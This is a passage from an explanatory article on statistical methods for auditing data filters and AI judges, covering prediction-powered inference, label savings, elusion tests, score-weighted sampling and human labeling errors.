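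They also used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. They estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models, using GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 as the judge and human labels for 10% of the 414 to 494 comparisons. In several of these cases, the uncorrected 90% intervals never contained the true rate. All the corrected methods had coverage near or above 90%, but their average interval widths differed greatly, at 27 to 30 percentage points for PPI++, 35 to 44 for plain PPI and 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen.

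The judges in this test were poor, so even PPI++ could extract little information from their labels. By the textbook formula, the 41 to 49 human labels alone would give an interval about 23 to 26 points wide. The experiment is good evidence for the ranking of the three corrections, but not that such judges reduce the number of human labels needed.

When a filter gives grades instead of two labels, PPI++ is no longer always the most precise choice. Its single weight treats every step up in grade as the same increase in the expected reference label. But documents graded 5 might be harmful much more often than those graded 4, while those graded 1 and 2 hardly differ. In Chen and colleagues' simulations with a three-point scale, PPI++ intervals remained valid in such cases, but estimating the average true value separately for each grade gave narrower intervals.

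Rogan–Gladen has an advantage when the labels come from a different collection with a different prevalence. Suppose an auditor reuses a labeled sample from an older crawl in which 4% of documents were harmful, and the filter's sensitivity and false positive rate haven't changed. Rogan–Gladen still gives 2% for the new corpus, because it takes only the error rates from the old sample. Plain PPI gives about 2.5%. PPI++ does even worse, at 3.2%, because it relies more on the share of harmful documents in the old sample. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern for plain PPI in a simulation where the true score was 50% and the score in the labeled set ranged from 25% to 75%. They therefore prefer Rogan–Gladen, since evaluators often label one set in advance and reuse it.

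But a change of source can also change the error rates. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this with two models' answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. For one judge, *s* − *f* (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) was 0.53 on answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.18 on answers by Gemma 3 12B. In one comparison, applying the judge's error rates on one model's answers to both models put the wrong model ahead, with an interval that excluded a tie.

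The same problem could be severe in a corpus with few harmful documents. If the filter's false positive rate is 4% on the new crawl instead of 3%, the flagged share rises to 5.52%, and Rogan–Gladen with the old rates estimates a prevalence of 3.3% instead of the true 2%. Filters make different mistakes on different dialects, topics and formats, so a shift of this size between crawls is plausible. Fiedler recommends measuring the error rates separately for each source before sharing them across sources. That requires human labels from the new corpus, and an auditor with a random sample of those can use PPI++ instead.

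## How many human labels does the correction save?

In the running example, PPI++ narrows the 95% margin from ±0.61 to ±0.52 percentage points. An auditor using only human labels would need about 2,730 rather than 2,000 to get the same margin. Using the filter's output on nearly 10 million documents therefore saves about 730 human labels.

### The limit set by correlation

The average of *n* human labels has variance Var(*y*)/*n*. With the best weight and unlimited classifier output, PPI++ reduces this to

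(1 − *r*²) × Var(*y*)/*n*,

where *r* is the correlation, across documents, between the classifier's output and the reference label. (It is not the error correlation between two classifiers.) The correction thus has the same effect as multiplying the number of labels by 1/(1 − *r*²), and for a given margin it saves a share *r*² of the labels.

| Correlation *r* | Factor 1/(1 − *r*²) | 2,000 labels do the work of | Labels saved |
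|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.10 | 2,200 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 2,670 | 25% |
| 0.52 (running example) | 1.37 | 2,730 | 27% |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 3,920 | 49% |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 10,530 | 81% |
| 0.95 | 10.26 | 20,510 | 90% |

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* proposes choosing among automatic metrics for translation by their average *r*² on a labeled sample. When the aim is to compare two systems, the relevant correlation is between the differences in their metric scores and the differences in their human scores.

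High correlations are hard to reach when harmful documents are rare. If the filter in the example caught every harmful document but still flagged 3% of the harmless ones, *r* would be only 0.63 and the factor 1.65. Reaching an *r* of 0.9 would take a sensitivity of about 90% and a false positive rate of about 0.2%. If half the documents were harmful, the original filter would give a factor of about 2.6.

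In an audit of only the documents that the filter kept, the filter's label saves no human labels, because it is the same for every document. The score behind that label may still save some. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) measured the benefit of using a language model's probabilities instead of its final labels in design-based supervised learning. On two datasets, the probabilities saved about 6% to 12% of the human labels needed for the same accuracy in a regression. On a third dataset, with 150 labeled comments, they saved 5.7%, 1.5% or almost none, depending on the model.

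### When the judge is no better than the model it evaluates

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, study evaluations in which a judge marks a model's answers as right or wrong and people check a random subset. They prove that no unbiased method using only the verdicts and the human labels can beat the factor 1/(1 − *r*²). Their main theorem shows that *r*² is at most one half when the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are. The correction then saves at most half the labels.

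Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and 900 of the judge's verdicts are also correct. At best, the judge catches all 100 wrong answers, and its 100 mistakes are all right answers that it marks as wrong. It then rejects 200 answers, half of which are right. In this case, *r*² is 0.44 and the factor is 1.8.

One version of the proof starts by replacing each verdict with *c*, the probability that an answer with that verdict is correct. This cannot lower *r*². If *b* is the share of the model's answers that are correct, then

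*r*² = 1 − E[*c*(1 − *c*)] / (*b*(1 − *b*)),

where E is the average over all answers. Now imagine drawing a new verdict for each answer, "right" with probability *c*. These verdicts would be wrong at a rate of *D* = 2E[*c*(1 − *c*)]. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge is no more accurate than the model, *D* is at least 1 − *b*, the model's own error rate. Substituting this gives

*r*² ≤ 1 − 1/(2*b*),

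which is never more than one half, because *b* is at most 1.

The limit rises as the judge improves. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the factor can be as high as 4. Shared blind spots lower the limit. For example, if each question has two possible answers and the judge misses every question the model misses, it approves all of the model's mistakes. The correction then saves at most one ninth of the labels.

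To see how many labels real judges could save, Dorner and colleagues calculated *r* on existing benchmarks. On MMLU, where they used the judge's own answers as the answer key, the factor stayed below 2 except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 chose the better of two chatbot answers, the factor came close to 2 for some of the six models but never reached it. Using the judge's probabilities raised the factor a little. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge on MMLU, it rose just above 2 for the slightly less accurate Llama 3 70B but stayed below 2 for the stronger Claude 3.5.

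These are best cases, because they assume that the evaluator knows the ideal weight. The models are also from 2024 or earlier. The theorem holds for newer models, but a new judge that evaluates an old model may be accurate enough that the limit doesn't apply. In the earlier studies that Dorner and colleagues reviewed, PPI rarely increased the effective number of labels by more than 50% and never doubled it.

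The algebra also applies to data filters if *b* is the share of harmless documents. If a filter makes more mistakes than there are harmful documents, the correction cannot save more than half the human labels. The filter in the running example misclassifies about 3.3% of documents and only 2% are harmful, so this limit applies to it.

The limit is expected to apply to a newly released model because the model may be better than every available judge, but nothing about a corpus prevents developers from training a more accurate filter. The filter described above, with 90% sensitivity and a false positive rate of 0.2%, makes one mistake in total for every five harmful documents. Its limit is therefore about 10, and its actual factor is about 5.

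### Why high agreement is not enough

Even a judge that nearly always agrees with people can be badly biased, because its few errors may all go in the same direction. If 95% of verdicts are correct, a model with a true score of 80% could receive anything from 75% to 85%. An evaluator who knew only the agreement rate could not be sure of ranking two models correctly unless their true scores were more than 10 points apart.

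Dorner and colleagues demonstrated the problem by using GPT-4's answers, which were 84% accurate, as the key for MMLU. They ranked Claude Sonnet against simulated versions of itself with some wrong answers corrected. The ranking was badly distorted because GPT-4's key marked some of the corrected answers as wrong. Random errors did far less harm. A simulated judge that was right only 60% of the time, and otherwise picked a wrong answer at random, left the ranking of real models almost intact.

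High agreement does not guarantee any saving. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and a judge approves 90% of its answers at random. The judge agrees with the truth 82% of the time and has no bias on average, but its verdicts contain no information about which answers are right, so using it saves no labels.

The average of the accuracy on positive items and the accuracy on negative items is a better guide. Dorner and colleagues prove that this average sets both a lower and an upper limit on *r*², but the limits are far apart when one label is rare. In the running example, they are 0.05 and 0.77, while the true value is 0.27. An auditor would do better to estimate *r* directly from the labeled sample.

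### The cost of estimating the weight

The factor 1/(1 − *r*²) assumes that the auditor knows the best weight. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Lunch*, worked out what it costs to estimate the weight from the labeled sample. If the labels and the classifier's outputs follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, PPI++ is more precise than the human labels alone only if *r* exceeds

1/√(*n* − 2).

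That is 0.24 with 20 labels and 0.14 with 50. A useless classifier should get zero weight, but a small sample almost always shows some correlation by chance. The auditor therefore gives the classifier some weight, which adds noise to the estimate.

Using the same labels twice also makes the confidence interval too narrow. The auditor chooses the weight that minimizes the variance in the sample, then estimates the variance from that same sample as if the weight had been fixed in advance. The resulting interval is always narrower than the one from human labels alone, even when the estimate is worse. Mani and colleagues tested this on predictions from AlphaFold, a model of protein structure. The predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with the true labels, but with 20 labels the intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than intervals from human labels alone.

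The proposed remedy is cross-fitting, in which the auditor splits the labels into two halves, estimates a weight from each half, applies it to the other half and averages the two results. This makes the estimate exactly unbiased, and in the experiments its intervals were about as reliable as those from human labels alone. But each weight comes from half as many labels, which raises the Gaussian threshold to 1/√(*n*/2 − 2), or 0.35 with 20 labels. On the AlphaFold data, the method needed about 20 labels to improve on the human labels alone, compared with about 10 without cross-fitting.

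Labels for rare harms are far from Gaussian, so these thresholds can be much too low. With *r* at 0.52, the Gaussian formula implies that cross-fitting improves the estimate from about 12 labels. Mani and colleagues' exact formula, which holds for any distribution, puts the threshold at about 160 for the running example. Even 160 documents contain only about three harmful ones, so a smaller sample has too few to show how well the filter detects them. With 2,000 labels, estimating the weight sacrifices little precision. Cross-fitting then makes the estimate as precise as one from about 2,660 labels without the correction, compared with 2,730 if the auditor knew the best weight.

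A similar problem arises when auditors use the same labels to train the classifier and to correct it. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (Lee and Kim, 2026) analyzes two solutions. One is to split the labels, and the other is to train on all of them and adjust the variance estimate for the reuse.

### Borrowing labels from related tasks

An audit may need many estimates at once, such as the prevalence of harmful text in each of 50 languages, with only a few labels for each. In *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026) use the labels from all the other tasks to fit a curve for each task that converts the classifier's score into the expected human rating. They then apply PPI to the converted scores, using only the task's own labels for the correction. If the curve is wrong for that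 task, the interval becomes wider but the estimate is not biased.

They prove that, in large samples, the conversion can improve on PPI++ only if the relationship between scores and human ratings is curved. Stretching or shifting the scores leaves *r* unchanged, so a straight-line conversion adds nothing beyond tuning the weight. The method therefore gives no such gain for a filter with only two labels, because a straight line can always join two points. It could help with raters that grade from 0 to 5.

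The team used the method to audit chatbots before the 2024 US presidential election, testing whether they changed the substance of their answers when users mentioned their race or party. Each of the 72 comparisons was between two versions of a prompt given to one of three models, and covered 186 questions. For 40 questions in each comparison, five people rated how similar the two answers were in meaning, which produced 14,400 ratings from 5,760 participants. GPT-5 mini rated the answers to all 186 questions.

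The new method gave the narrowest intervals of the methods compared, but the audit could not test whether they contained the true averages, which are unknown. In a separate trial that treated GPT-5 mini's ratings as the truth, the method also had the smallest errors. But tuning the weight on so few labels made the intervals too narrow, as Mani and colleagues would predict, so Emmenegger and colleagues fixed the weight at 1 for the human data.

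### Choosing where to spend the labels

Auditors can also give more labels to the tasks where the classifier is least helpful. If *A* is the variance that remains in a task after the correction, *w* the importance of the task and *c* the cost of a label, the best number of labels is proportional to

√(*wA*/*c*).

The auditor doesn't know *A* in advance. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, estimate it as labels come in and assign each new label to the task where it seems likely to reduce error most. They tested this on a survey of more than 2,000 people in which a language model predicted each person's answers to 68 questions. The remaining variance ranged from 0.024 to 0.239 across the questions, so the hardest question needed about three times as many labels as the easiest.

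The method saved at most 4.5% of human labels compared with an equal split that used the same correction. Compared with splitting the labels equally and using no AI predictions, it saved at most 6.9%. In simulated data, where the tasks differed more, it saved up to 22.7% compared with the equal split. The method is therefore likely to save an auditor a worthwhile number of labels only if the filter's reliability differs widely between parts of the corpus.

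Active selection applies the same idea to single items. Items that the model seems likely to get wrong have a higher chance of human labeling, and the usual weighting keeps the estimate unbiased. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024) selected items by a language model's stated confidence. This reduced the number of human labels needed by more than 25% in each of three tasks, on politeness, stance and bias in text.

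Later tests were less encouraging. In *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation* (2026), Sfyraki and Wang reran the published code of an earlier method on survey data and found that choosing items purely at random gave slightly narrower intervals than a half-and-half mix of random and uncertainty-based selection. They got similar results on two other real datasets and a synthetic one. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that no selection rule was best on every dataset and that random selection was competitive.

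Active selection can go wrong when the filter is confident but mistaken. With 2,000 random labels, each missed harmful document in the sample represents 5,000 documents. If the filter is confident that a harmful document is harmless, and the auditor therefore cuts its chance of selection to 1 in 50,000, that document represents 50,000 when it is sampled. A few such documents can dominate the estimate, and a filter with blind spots will be confident about many of the documents it misses. However, Sfyraki and Wang's analysis suggests that unreliable uncertainty scores may not fully explain their result.

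Much larger savings are possible when many other models have already been scored on the same items. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, used past benchmark results to predict which questions would be most informative about a new model. They matched the interval width of random selection with as little as a fifth of the questions. This mainly saves runs of the new model, but it also saves human labels if experts have to grade the answers. A new web crawl has no comparable history because nobody has labeled its documents before.

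An auditor who labels items one at a time may also be tempted to stop as soon as the result looks good. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) points out that ordinary confidence intervals lose their guarantee when labeling stops this way. The auditor must either fix the number of labels in advance or use intervals that remain valid whenever labeling stops, which the paper provides for estimates such as prevalence.

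## How should rare harmful documents be sampled?

After filtering, harmful documents can be so rare that a random sample contains only a few, or none. In the running example, about one kept document in 240 is harmful. An auditor can read enough random documents to set a useful limit on the share that is harmful, or can use a classifier's scores to pick documents that are more likely to be harmful. The second approach finds more harmful documents per label, but it can fail badly where the classifier has a blind spot.

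### What a clean sample proves

If a share *p* of the documents is harmful, the chance that *n* random documents include no harmful one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An auditor who finds none can rule out any *p* that would make this result unlikely, say less than 5% likely. The upper limit is therefore the *p* that solves

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A clean sample of 300 documents gives a limit of about 1%, and a limit of 0.1% requires a clean sample of about 3,000.

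Each harmful document in the sample raises the limit, to about 4.7/*n* after one and 6.3/*n* after two. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) gives an example in which a search leaves out 70,000 sentences and an auditor reads 300 of them. If none is relevant, the auditor can state with 97.5% confidence that the search missed at most 853 relevant sentences. One relevant sentence raises the limit to 1,287, and two raise it to 1,668.

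A dataset therefore has to be well below the limit to pass reliably. If 0.05% of its documents are harmful, half of a 0.1% limit, a random sample of 3,000 will contain no harmful documents only 22% of the time. At 0.01%, this rises to 74%.

The rule also assumes that readers recognize every harmful document they see. Epping and Caplin (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, describe a "prevalence effect" that makes people miss positive cases more often when they are rare. If readers recognize only half of the harmful documents, the limit doubles to 6/*n*.

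### Testing what the filter left behind

Lawyers have long faced the same problem. In US lawsuits, each side must hand over documents relevant to the case, and lawyers use keyword searches or classifiers to find them among millions. They call the documents the search doesn't select the null set, and the elusion rate is the share of those documents that are relevant. An elusion test estimates that rate from a random sample of the null set.

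For a training-data filter, the null set is the documents it kept. In the running example, 2,000 labels from the 9,546,000 kept documents yield about 8 harmful ones, or 0.4%. The exact binomial 95% interval is 0.17% to 0.79%, or roughly 16,500 to 75,000 missed documents. If the auditor knows that the filter removed 160,000 harmful documents, the filter's sensitivity is between 68% and 91%. The textbook formula would put the number missed between 12,000 and 65,000, which is too low at both ends because the formula treats a lopsided distribution as symmetric.

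Sampling only the kept documents gains little here, because they make up 95% of the corpus. A sample of 2,000 kept documents would contain 8.4 missed documents on average, compared with 8.0 in a sample of the same size from the whole corpus. The gain is larger when a filter removes a large part of the corpus.

Labels from the removed documents cannot replace an elusion test. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that these labels cannot usefully limit how many harmful documents the classifier missed, because the labels would be the same even if every kept document were harmful.

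They also prove how many labels any valid audit needs. Let *N*₀ be the number of kept documents and *m* the number of misses the auditor wants to rule out. Suppose that the audit may wrongly rule them out with probability at most *δ*, and that it must succeed with probability at least 1 − *β* when the filter missed nothing. It then has to label, on average, at least

(1 − *β* − *δ*) × *N*₀/*m*

of the kept documents. The proof hides *m* harmful documents at random among the kept ones. An audit that reads *T* documents comes across a hidden one with probability at most *mT*/*N*₀. If it comes across none, it sees exactly what it would see in a clean corpus, and so passes the corpus too often unless *T* is large.

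Any audit with both error probabilities at 5% needs at least about 860 labels to show that the filter in the running example missed fewer than 10,000 documents. A simple random sample needs about 2,860 labels, all of them clean. To show that the filter missed fewer than 1,000, it needs about 28,600. The theorem holds for any rule for choosing documents, including one based on a classifier's score. Using a score can therefore reduce the number of labels below the theorem's bound only if the auditor assumes something about where the harmful documents are.

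### What legal review requires

Courts have ordered elusion tests, which sample the documents a search did not return. In *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al.* (2018), a drug company objected to the cost of running such a test on its keyword search but offered no evidence of that cost. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois found a random sample reasonable and proportionate to the case, while noting that disclosure "need not be perfect."

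The plaintiffs had proposed a sample with 95% confidence and a margin of 2 percentage points, a common choice in the field that takes 2,399 documents. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on that number. A margin of 2 points is far too wide for rare documents. In the running example, 2% of the kept documents is about 190,000, more than all the harmful documents the filter removed. Because harmful documents are so rare, a sample of 2,399 would actually give a margin of about 0.26 points, but an auditor who planned only for 2 points could not know whether that was enough.

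A second order from the same district, by Magistrate Judge Gilbert (2018) in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, sets out a more detailed protocol. When a party uses a classifier, the protocol requires a sample of 3,000 documents: 500 that the review found relevant, 500 that human reviewers rejected, and 2,000 that the classifier excluded from human review. A lawyer who knows the case reads them all in one batch, without knowing which group each came from. The parties then scale up the counts to estimate recall, or sensitivity.

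A data auditor could use the same design with 500 removed documents and 2,000 kept ones. In the running example, about 176 of the removed documents and 8 of the kept ones would be harmful. Scaled up, these counts give an estimated 160,000 harmful documents caught and 38,000 missed, for a sensitivity of 81%. Mixing the two groups also raises the share of harmful documents in the batch to about 7%, compared with 0.4% among kept documents alone, which may help readers stay alert.

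The order says that an estimated recall of 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review, but not decisive. The parties must also consider whether the missed documents are new and important or just duplicates. The order sets no confidence level, and the uncertainty can be large. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari calculate a lower limit on sensitivity by combining a lower limit on the documents caught with an upper limit on those missed. For the sample above, that limit is only 65% with 95% confidence, although the estimate is 81%.

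Small samples make this worse. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, gives an example in which a search finds 1,000 relevant documents and misses 3,000 among the 100,000 documents it did not retrieve, so its recall is 25%. With 100 labels each from the retrieved and unretrieved documents, the average estimate is 31%. About 5% of the time, the unretrieved sample contains nothing relevant and estimated recall is 100%. Webber points out that a party grading its own work by such estimates has an incentive to take a smaller sample. In many of his tests, the usual confidence intervals based on the normal distribution also contained the true recall less often than their stated confidence level.

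*Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) describes a test in which a review must find a set number of documents from a random sample of relevant ones. With a sample of 14, the review must find all 14 to be certified at 80% recall with 95% confidence, because a review with exactly 80% recall would find them all only 4.4% of the time (0.8¹⁴). With a sample of 158, it must find 135.

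A filter with 90% sensitivity would pass the test with 14 harmful documents only 23% of the time, and the test with 158 about 97% of the time. But if 2% of a corpus is harmful, an auditor must label about 700 random documents to get 14 harmful ones, and about 7,900 to get 158.

Lewis and colleagues also criticize a common practice, accept on zero. Reviewers sample the null set. If they find anything relevant, they use the sample to improve the classifier, then test again until a sample comes back clean. If 1% of the kept documents are harmful, a sample of 299 will be clean 5% of the time. If the improvements do nothing, five attempts give a 23% chance of at least one clean sample, which the auditor would report as 95% confidence that the share is below 1%. The auditor can avoid this by fixing the number of attempts in advance and dividing the 5% error rate among them.

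An elusion test must also cover every stage of a filter. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) gives an example in which a keyword search, a classifier and human reviewers have recall of 70%, 80% and 75%, so using them in sequence finds only 42% of the relevant documents. Similarly, in O'Brien and colleagues' two-stage biology filter, testing only the documents that the classifier passed would miss everything that the word list had failed to flag.

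Recall weights every missed document equally. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) criticizes existing stopping rules because they count relevant documents without considering what each one contains or how much effort it takes to find more. The same objection applies to training data, where one set of working instructions for a weapon may matter more than a thousand insults.

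### Sampling by score

An auditor can find more harmful documents with the same number of labels by sampling high-scoring documents more often. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the image-sharing site Pinterest has run daily for more than a year to estimate the share of views that go to posts that break a given rule.

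Each post *j* first gets a sampling weight,

*w*ⱼ = *C*ⱼ^*ν* × (*s*ⱼ^*γ* + *ε*),

where *C*ⱼ is its number of views that day and *s*ⱼ is a risk score from a safety model. The exponents *ν* and *γ* set how strongly views and scores affect selection, and Pinterest normally sets both to 1. In a data audit, *C*ⱼ could be a document's length in tokens, or 1 if every document counts equally.

The small constant *ε* gives posts with a score of zero some chance of being sampled, which any later reweighting requires. Posts without a score receive a typical one, such as the day's median, so that new content can also be sampled.

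The system then draws posts with probabilities *p*ⱼ proportional to their weights. Of two posts with the same number of views, one with a score of 0.5 is about 50 times as likely to be drawn as one with a score of 0.01. To undo this, the system divides each sampled post's views by *p*ⱼ, so the second post counts 50 times as much when it does appear. The estimated prevalence is

Σ(*C*ⱼ*Y*ⱼ/*p*ⱼ) / Σ(*C*ⱼ/*p*ⱼ),

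where the sums run over the sampled posts and *Y*ⱼ is 1 if the post breaks the rule and 0 otherwise. On average, the chance of selection cancels out, so a poor risk score makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it in large samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses the same principle to estimate how often a language model gives harmful answers. It samples from a different model and reweights the results.

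Unequal weights have a cost, because a few posts with large weights can dominate the estimate. Pinterest monitors this with the effective sample size,

(Σ*a*ⱼ)² / Σ*a*ⱼ²,

where *a*ⱼ is *C*ⱼ/*p*ⱼ. It equals the number of sampled posts if all the *a*ⱼ are equal, and approaches 1 if a single post dominates.

Dobi and colleagues tested the tradeoff on 300,000 simulated posts with 10,000 draws. Raising *γ* from 0 to 1 increased the share of violating posts in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the interval by 46%. At *γ* = 2, the interval shrank by roughly another 15%, but the effective sample size fell to 8% of the draws. At *γ* = 4, a fifth of the sampled posts were violating, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at *γ* = 1 because a handful of posts with low chances of selection dominated each estimate. On the real site, for three kinds of rule violation, using scores made violating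 posts 6 to 11 times as common in the sample.

### False positives when harm is rare

A language model labels most of Pinterest's samples. Reweighting corrects for how the system chose the posts, but not for wrong labels, which distort the measured prevalence just as a filter's errors do.

If 0.1% of a million posts break a rule and the labeler wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, it flags up to 1,000 violating posts and 999 harmless ones. About half of its detections are then false, and measured prevalence is about twice the true figure. On its own, missing a tenth of the violating posts would lower measured prevalence by only 10%. Pinterest therefore tunes its prompts to reduce false positives first, while keeping sensitivity above a minimum.

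Pinterest has people check a random part of each sample, and applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when false positives become a noticeable part of the total. But measuring a very low false positive rate takes many human labels. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 posts that people have labeled harmless, with no false positives among them. The same arithmetic applies to human mistakes when people are the main labelers.

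### How a blind spot becomes hidden variance

The floor gives every document some chance of being sampled, but that chance can be tiny. In their simulations, Dobi and colleagues set *ε* to one millionth. Suppose an auditor uses that floor for the kept documents in the running example, the average score is 0.01, and 20,000 harmful documents have scores of practically zero. The chance that any of those 20,000 appears among 2,000 draws is about 1 in 2,400. The method is still unbiased in theory, because such a document gets an enormous weight in the rare audit that includes it, but nearly every actual audit would miss the whole group.

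A less extreme design has the same problem. Suppose that the auditor divides the kept documents into two groups by score:

- 546,000 high-scored documents, of which 22,000 (4%) are harmful, receive 1,800 labels.
- 9 million low-scored documents, of which 18,000 (0.2%) are harmful, receive 200 labels.

The low-scored sample has a 67% chance (0.998²⁰⁰) of containing no harmful documents. If it contains one, that document counts as 45,000 harmful documents in the estimate. The true total is 40,000, and the table shows the resulting estimates of it, assuming the estimate for the high-scored group is exact.

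| Harmful documents in the low-scored sample | How often | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 22,000 |
| 1 | 27% | 67,000 |
| 2 | 5% | 112,000 |
| 3 or more | 1% | 157,000 or more |

These estimates average out to 40,000, but in two thirds of the audits the estimate is little more than half the true number. The standard 95% interval is also too narrow in those audits. It estimates each group's variance from the sample, and a sample with no harmful documents has a variance of zero. The low-scored group, with 94% of the documents, then adds nothing to the interval's width, and the interval runs from about 17,000 to 27,000. Over many audits, the standard interval would contain the true number only about a third of the time.

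The true margin of this design is about ±56,000 documents. A simple random sample of 2,000 would have a margin of ±27,000, so sampling by score has roughly doubled the uncertainty while appearing to reduce it. The bootstrap, which Pinterest uses for its intervals, would not help. It resamples the labeled documents, so it cannot draw a harmful document that the sample does not contain.

The effective sample size does show the problem in this case, since it is only about 225 because the 200 low-scored documents carry most of the weight. Pinterest's rule of thumb for the margin, 1.96 × √(prevalence/effective sample size), gives about ±60,000 documents even when the low-scored sample is clean, which is close to the true margin. But the effective sample size doesn't reveal every problem. When Dobi and colleagues made their simulated risk scores much less accurate, the interval became 63% wider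 while the effective sample size rose slightly, so they also monitor the number of violating posts in the sample.

### Protecting the audit against blind spots

One remedy is to set a minimum number of labels for the low-scored group. The auditor can decide how many missed documents in that group would be unacceptable, then apply the rule of three. Ruling out 18,000 misses among 9 million documents takes 3 × 9,000,000/18,000, or 1,500 labels. With that many, the chance of finding none of the 18,000 falls from 67% to 5%. If the other 500 labels go to the high-scored group, the true margin is about ±22,000, so using the score is still somewhat better than simple random sampling, but by much less than the narrow interval suggested.

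With continuous weights like Pinterest's, a higher floor has the same effect. If every document counts equally, *γ* is 1, and *ε* equals the average score, then every document is at least half as likely to be drawn as in a simple random sample, so the variance is at most about twice that of simple random sampling, however wrong the scores are.

Exact intervals keep auditors from mistaking a clean sample for proof that there are no harmful documents. For the low-scored group, 200 clean labels give a 97.5% upper limit of 1.8% on the harmful share, or about 164,000 documents. Adding the limit for the high-scored group gives a total of at most about 192,000 harmful documents, with 95% confidence. This interval is too wide to be of much use, but it shows that 200 labels were not enough.

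The auditor can also divide the corpus by features other than the filter's score, such as language, source, topic or length. Webber notes that such groups, called strata, make estimates more precise when prevalence differs between them. They are especially useful against blind spots because filters tend to fail on particular kinds of text. Suppose that 15,000 of the 18,000 low-scored harmful documents are among 500,000 posts from one type of forum. A random sample of 200 low-scored documents would include about 11 of those posts, and probably none of the 11 would be harmful. If the auditor made the forum posts a separate stratum and labeled 200 of them, about 6 would be harmful, and the chance of finding none would be 0.2%.

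The auditor has to choose the strata before seeing the labels and can only guess where the filter is weak. A second model's scores may help, but less so if it shares the filter's blind spots. The auditor should therefore always label some documents drawn at random from the whole kept corpus, in case the harmful documents are somewhere that neither the scores nor the strata would suggest.

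## What if the human labels are wrong or out of date?

Every correction described so far treats the human labels as the truth, so it passes their errors on in full. Suppose that readers recognize a share *s*ₕ of the harmful documents and wrongly label a share *f*ₕ of the harmless ones as harmful. Given a random sample from the corpus, the corrected estimate then tends toward

*s*ₕ*π* + *f*ₕ(1 − *π*).

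This is the formula for the share of documents that a filter flags, with the readers' error rates in place of the filter's. The table applies it to the running example, where the true prevalence is 2% and the filter's true sensitivity is 80%.

| Readers' mistakes | Corrected prevalence | Filter's measured sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 80% |
| Miss a random quarter of harmful documents | 1.5% | 80% |
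| Miss exactly the 40,000 documents that the filter misses | 1.6% | 100% |
| Label a random 1% of harmless documents harmful | 3.0% | 55% |

Readers who miss a random quarter of the harmful documents overlook 50,000 of them, but they still measure the filter's sensitivity correctly, because it catches 80% of the documents they find. If they instead miss the same documents as the filter, they overlook fewer but measure its sensitivity as 100%.

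A larger sample narrows the interval around the wrong value without correcting the error. With 2,000 labels from readers who miss a random quarter of the positive examples, a typical PPI++ interval runs from about 1.0% to 2.0%. With 20,000 such labels, it runs from 1.35% to 1.65%, well below the true value.

### Careless mistakes

Some wrong labels are mistakes that a reader would correct on a second look. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) describes a recheck of 100 human labels for research papers, all of which had already passed quality control. The recheck found that 26% were wrong, often because the readers had overlooked a detail. The team used output from GPT-4.1 mini in the recheck, which may have swayed some of their decisions.

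Extra readings help with lapses. If three people read each document and each independently misses a quarter of the harmful ones, their majority vote misses only 16%, and the estimate rises from 1.5% to 1.7%. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which labels what a text reveals about its speaker, describes an approach that takes less work, in which an expert rereads only a subset chosen for disagreement.

In the running example, an expert could reread every sampled document on which the reader and the filter disagree. If the readers miss a random quarter and the expert makes no mistakes, this recovers four fifths of the missed documents and brings the estimate to 1.9%. The filter's measured sensitivity rises to 84%, which is slightly too high because the expert doesn't reread documents that both the reader and the filter missed. If the readers miss exactly what the filter misses, rereading the disagreements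 recovers nothing. The expert should therefore also reread a random sample of the documents on which the reader and the filter agree.

### Different readings of the definition

Careful, consistent readers can still apply a different definition from the one the developer meant. The four language models in Wang and Song's test counted abuse of individuals as hate speech, while the benchmark did not. If the developer shares the benchmark's definition, human labels that follow that definition correct the models' mistake.

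But suppose the developer's policy does cover such abuse and the filter follows it, while the readers overlook that clause. The correction then replaces right answers with wrong ones. If 100,000 of the filter's 294,000 apparent false positives are abuse of this kind, the true prevalence is 3% rather than 2%, and the filter's precision is 57% rather than 35%.

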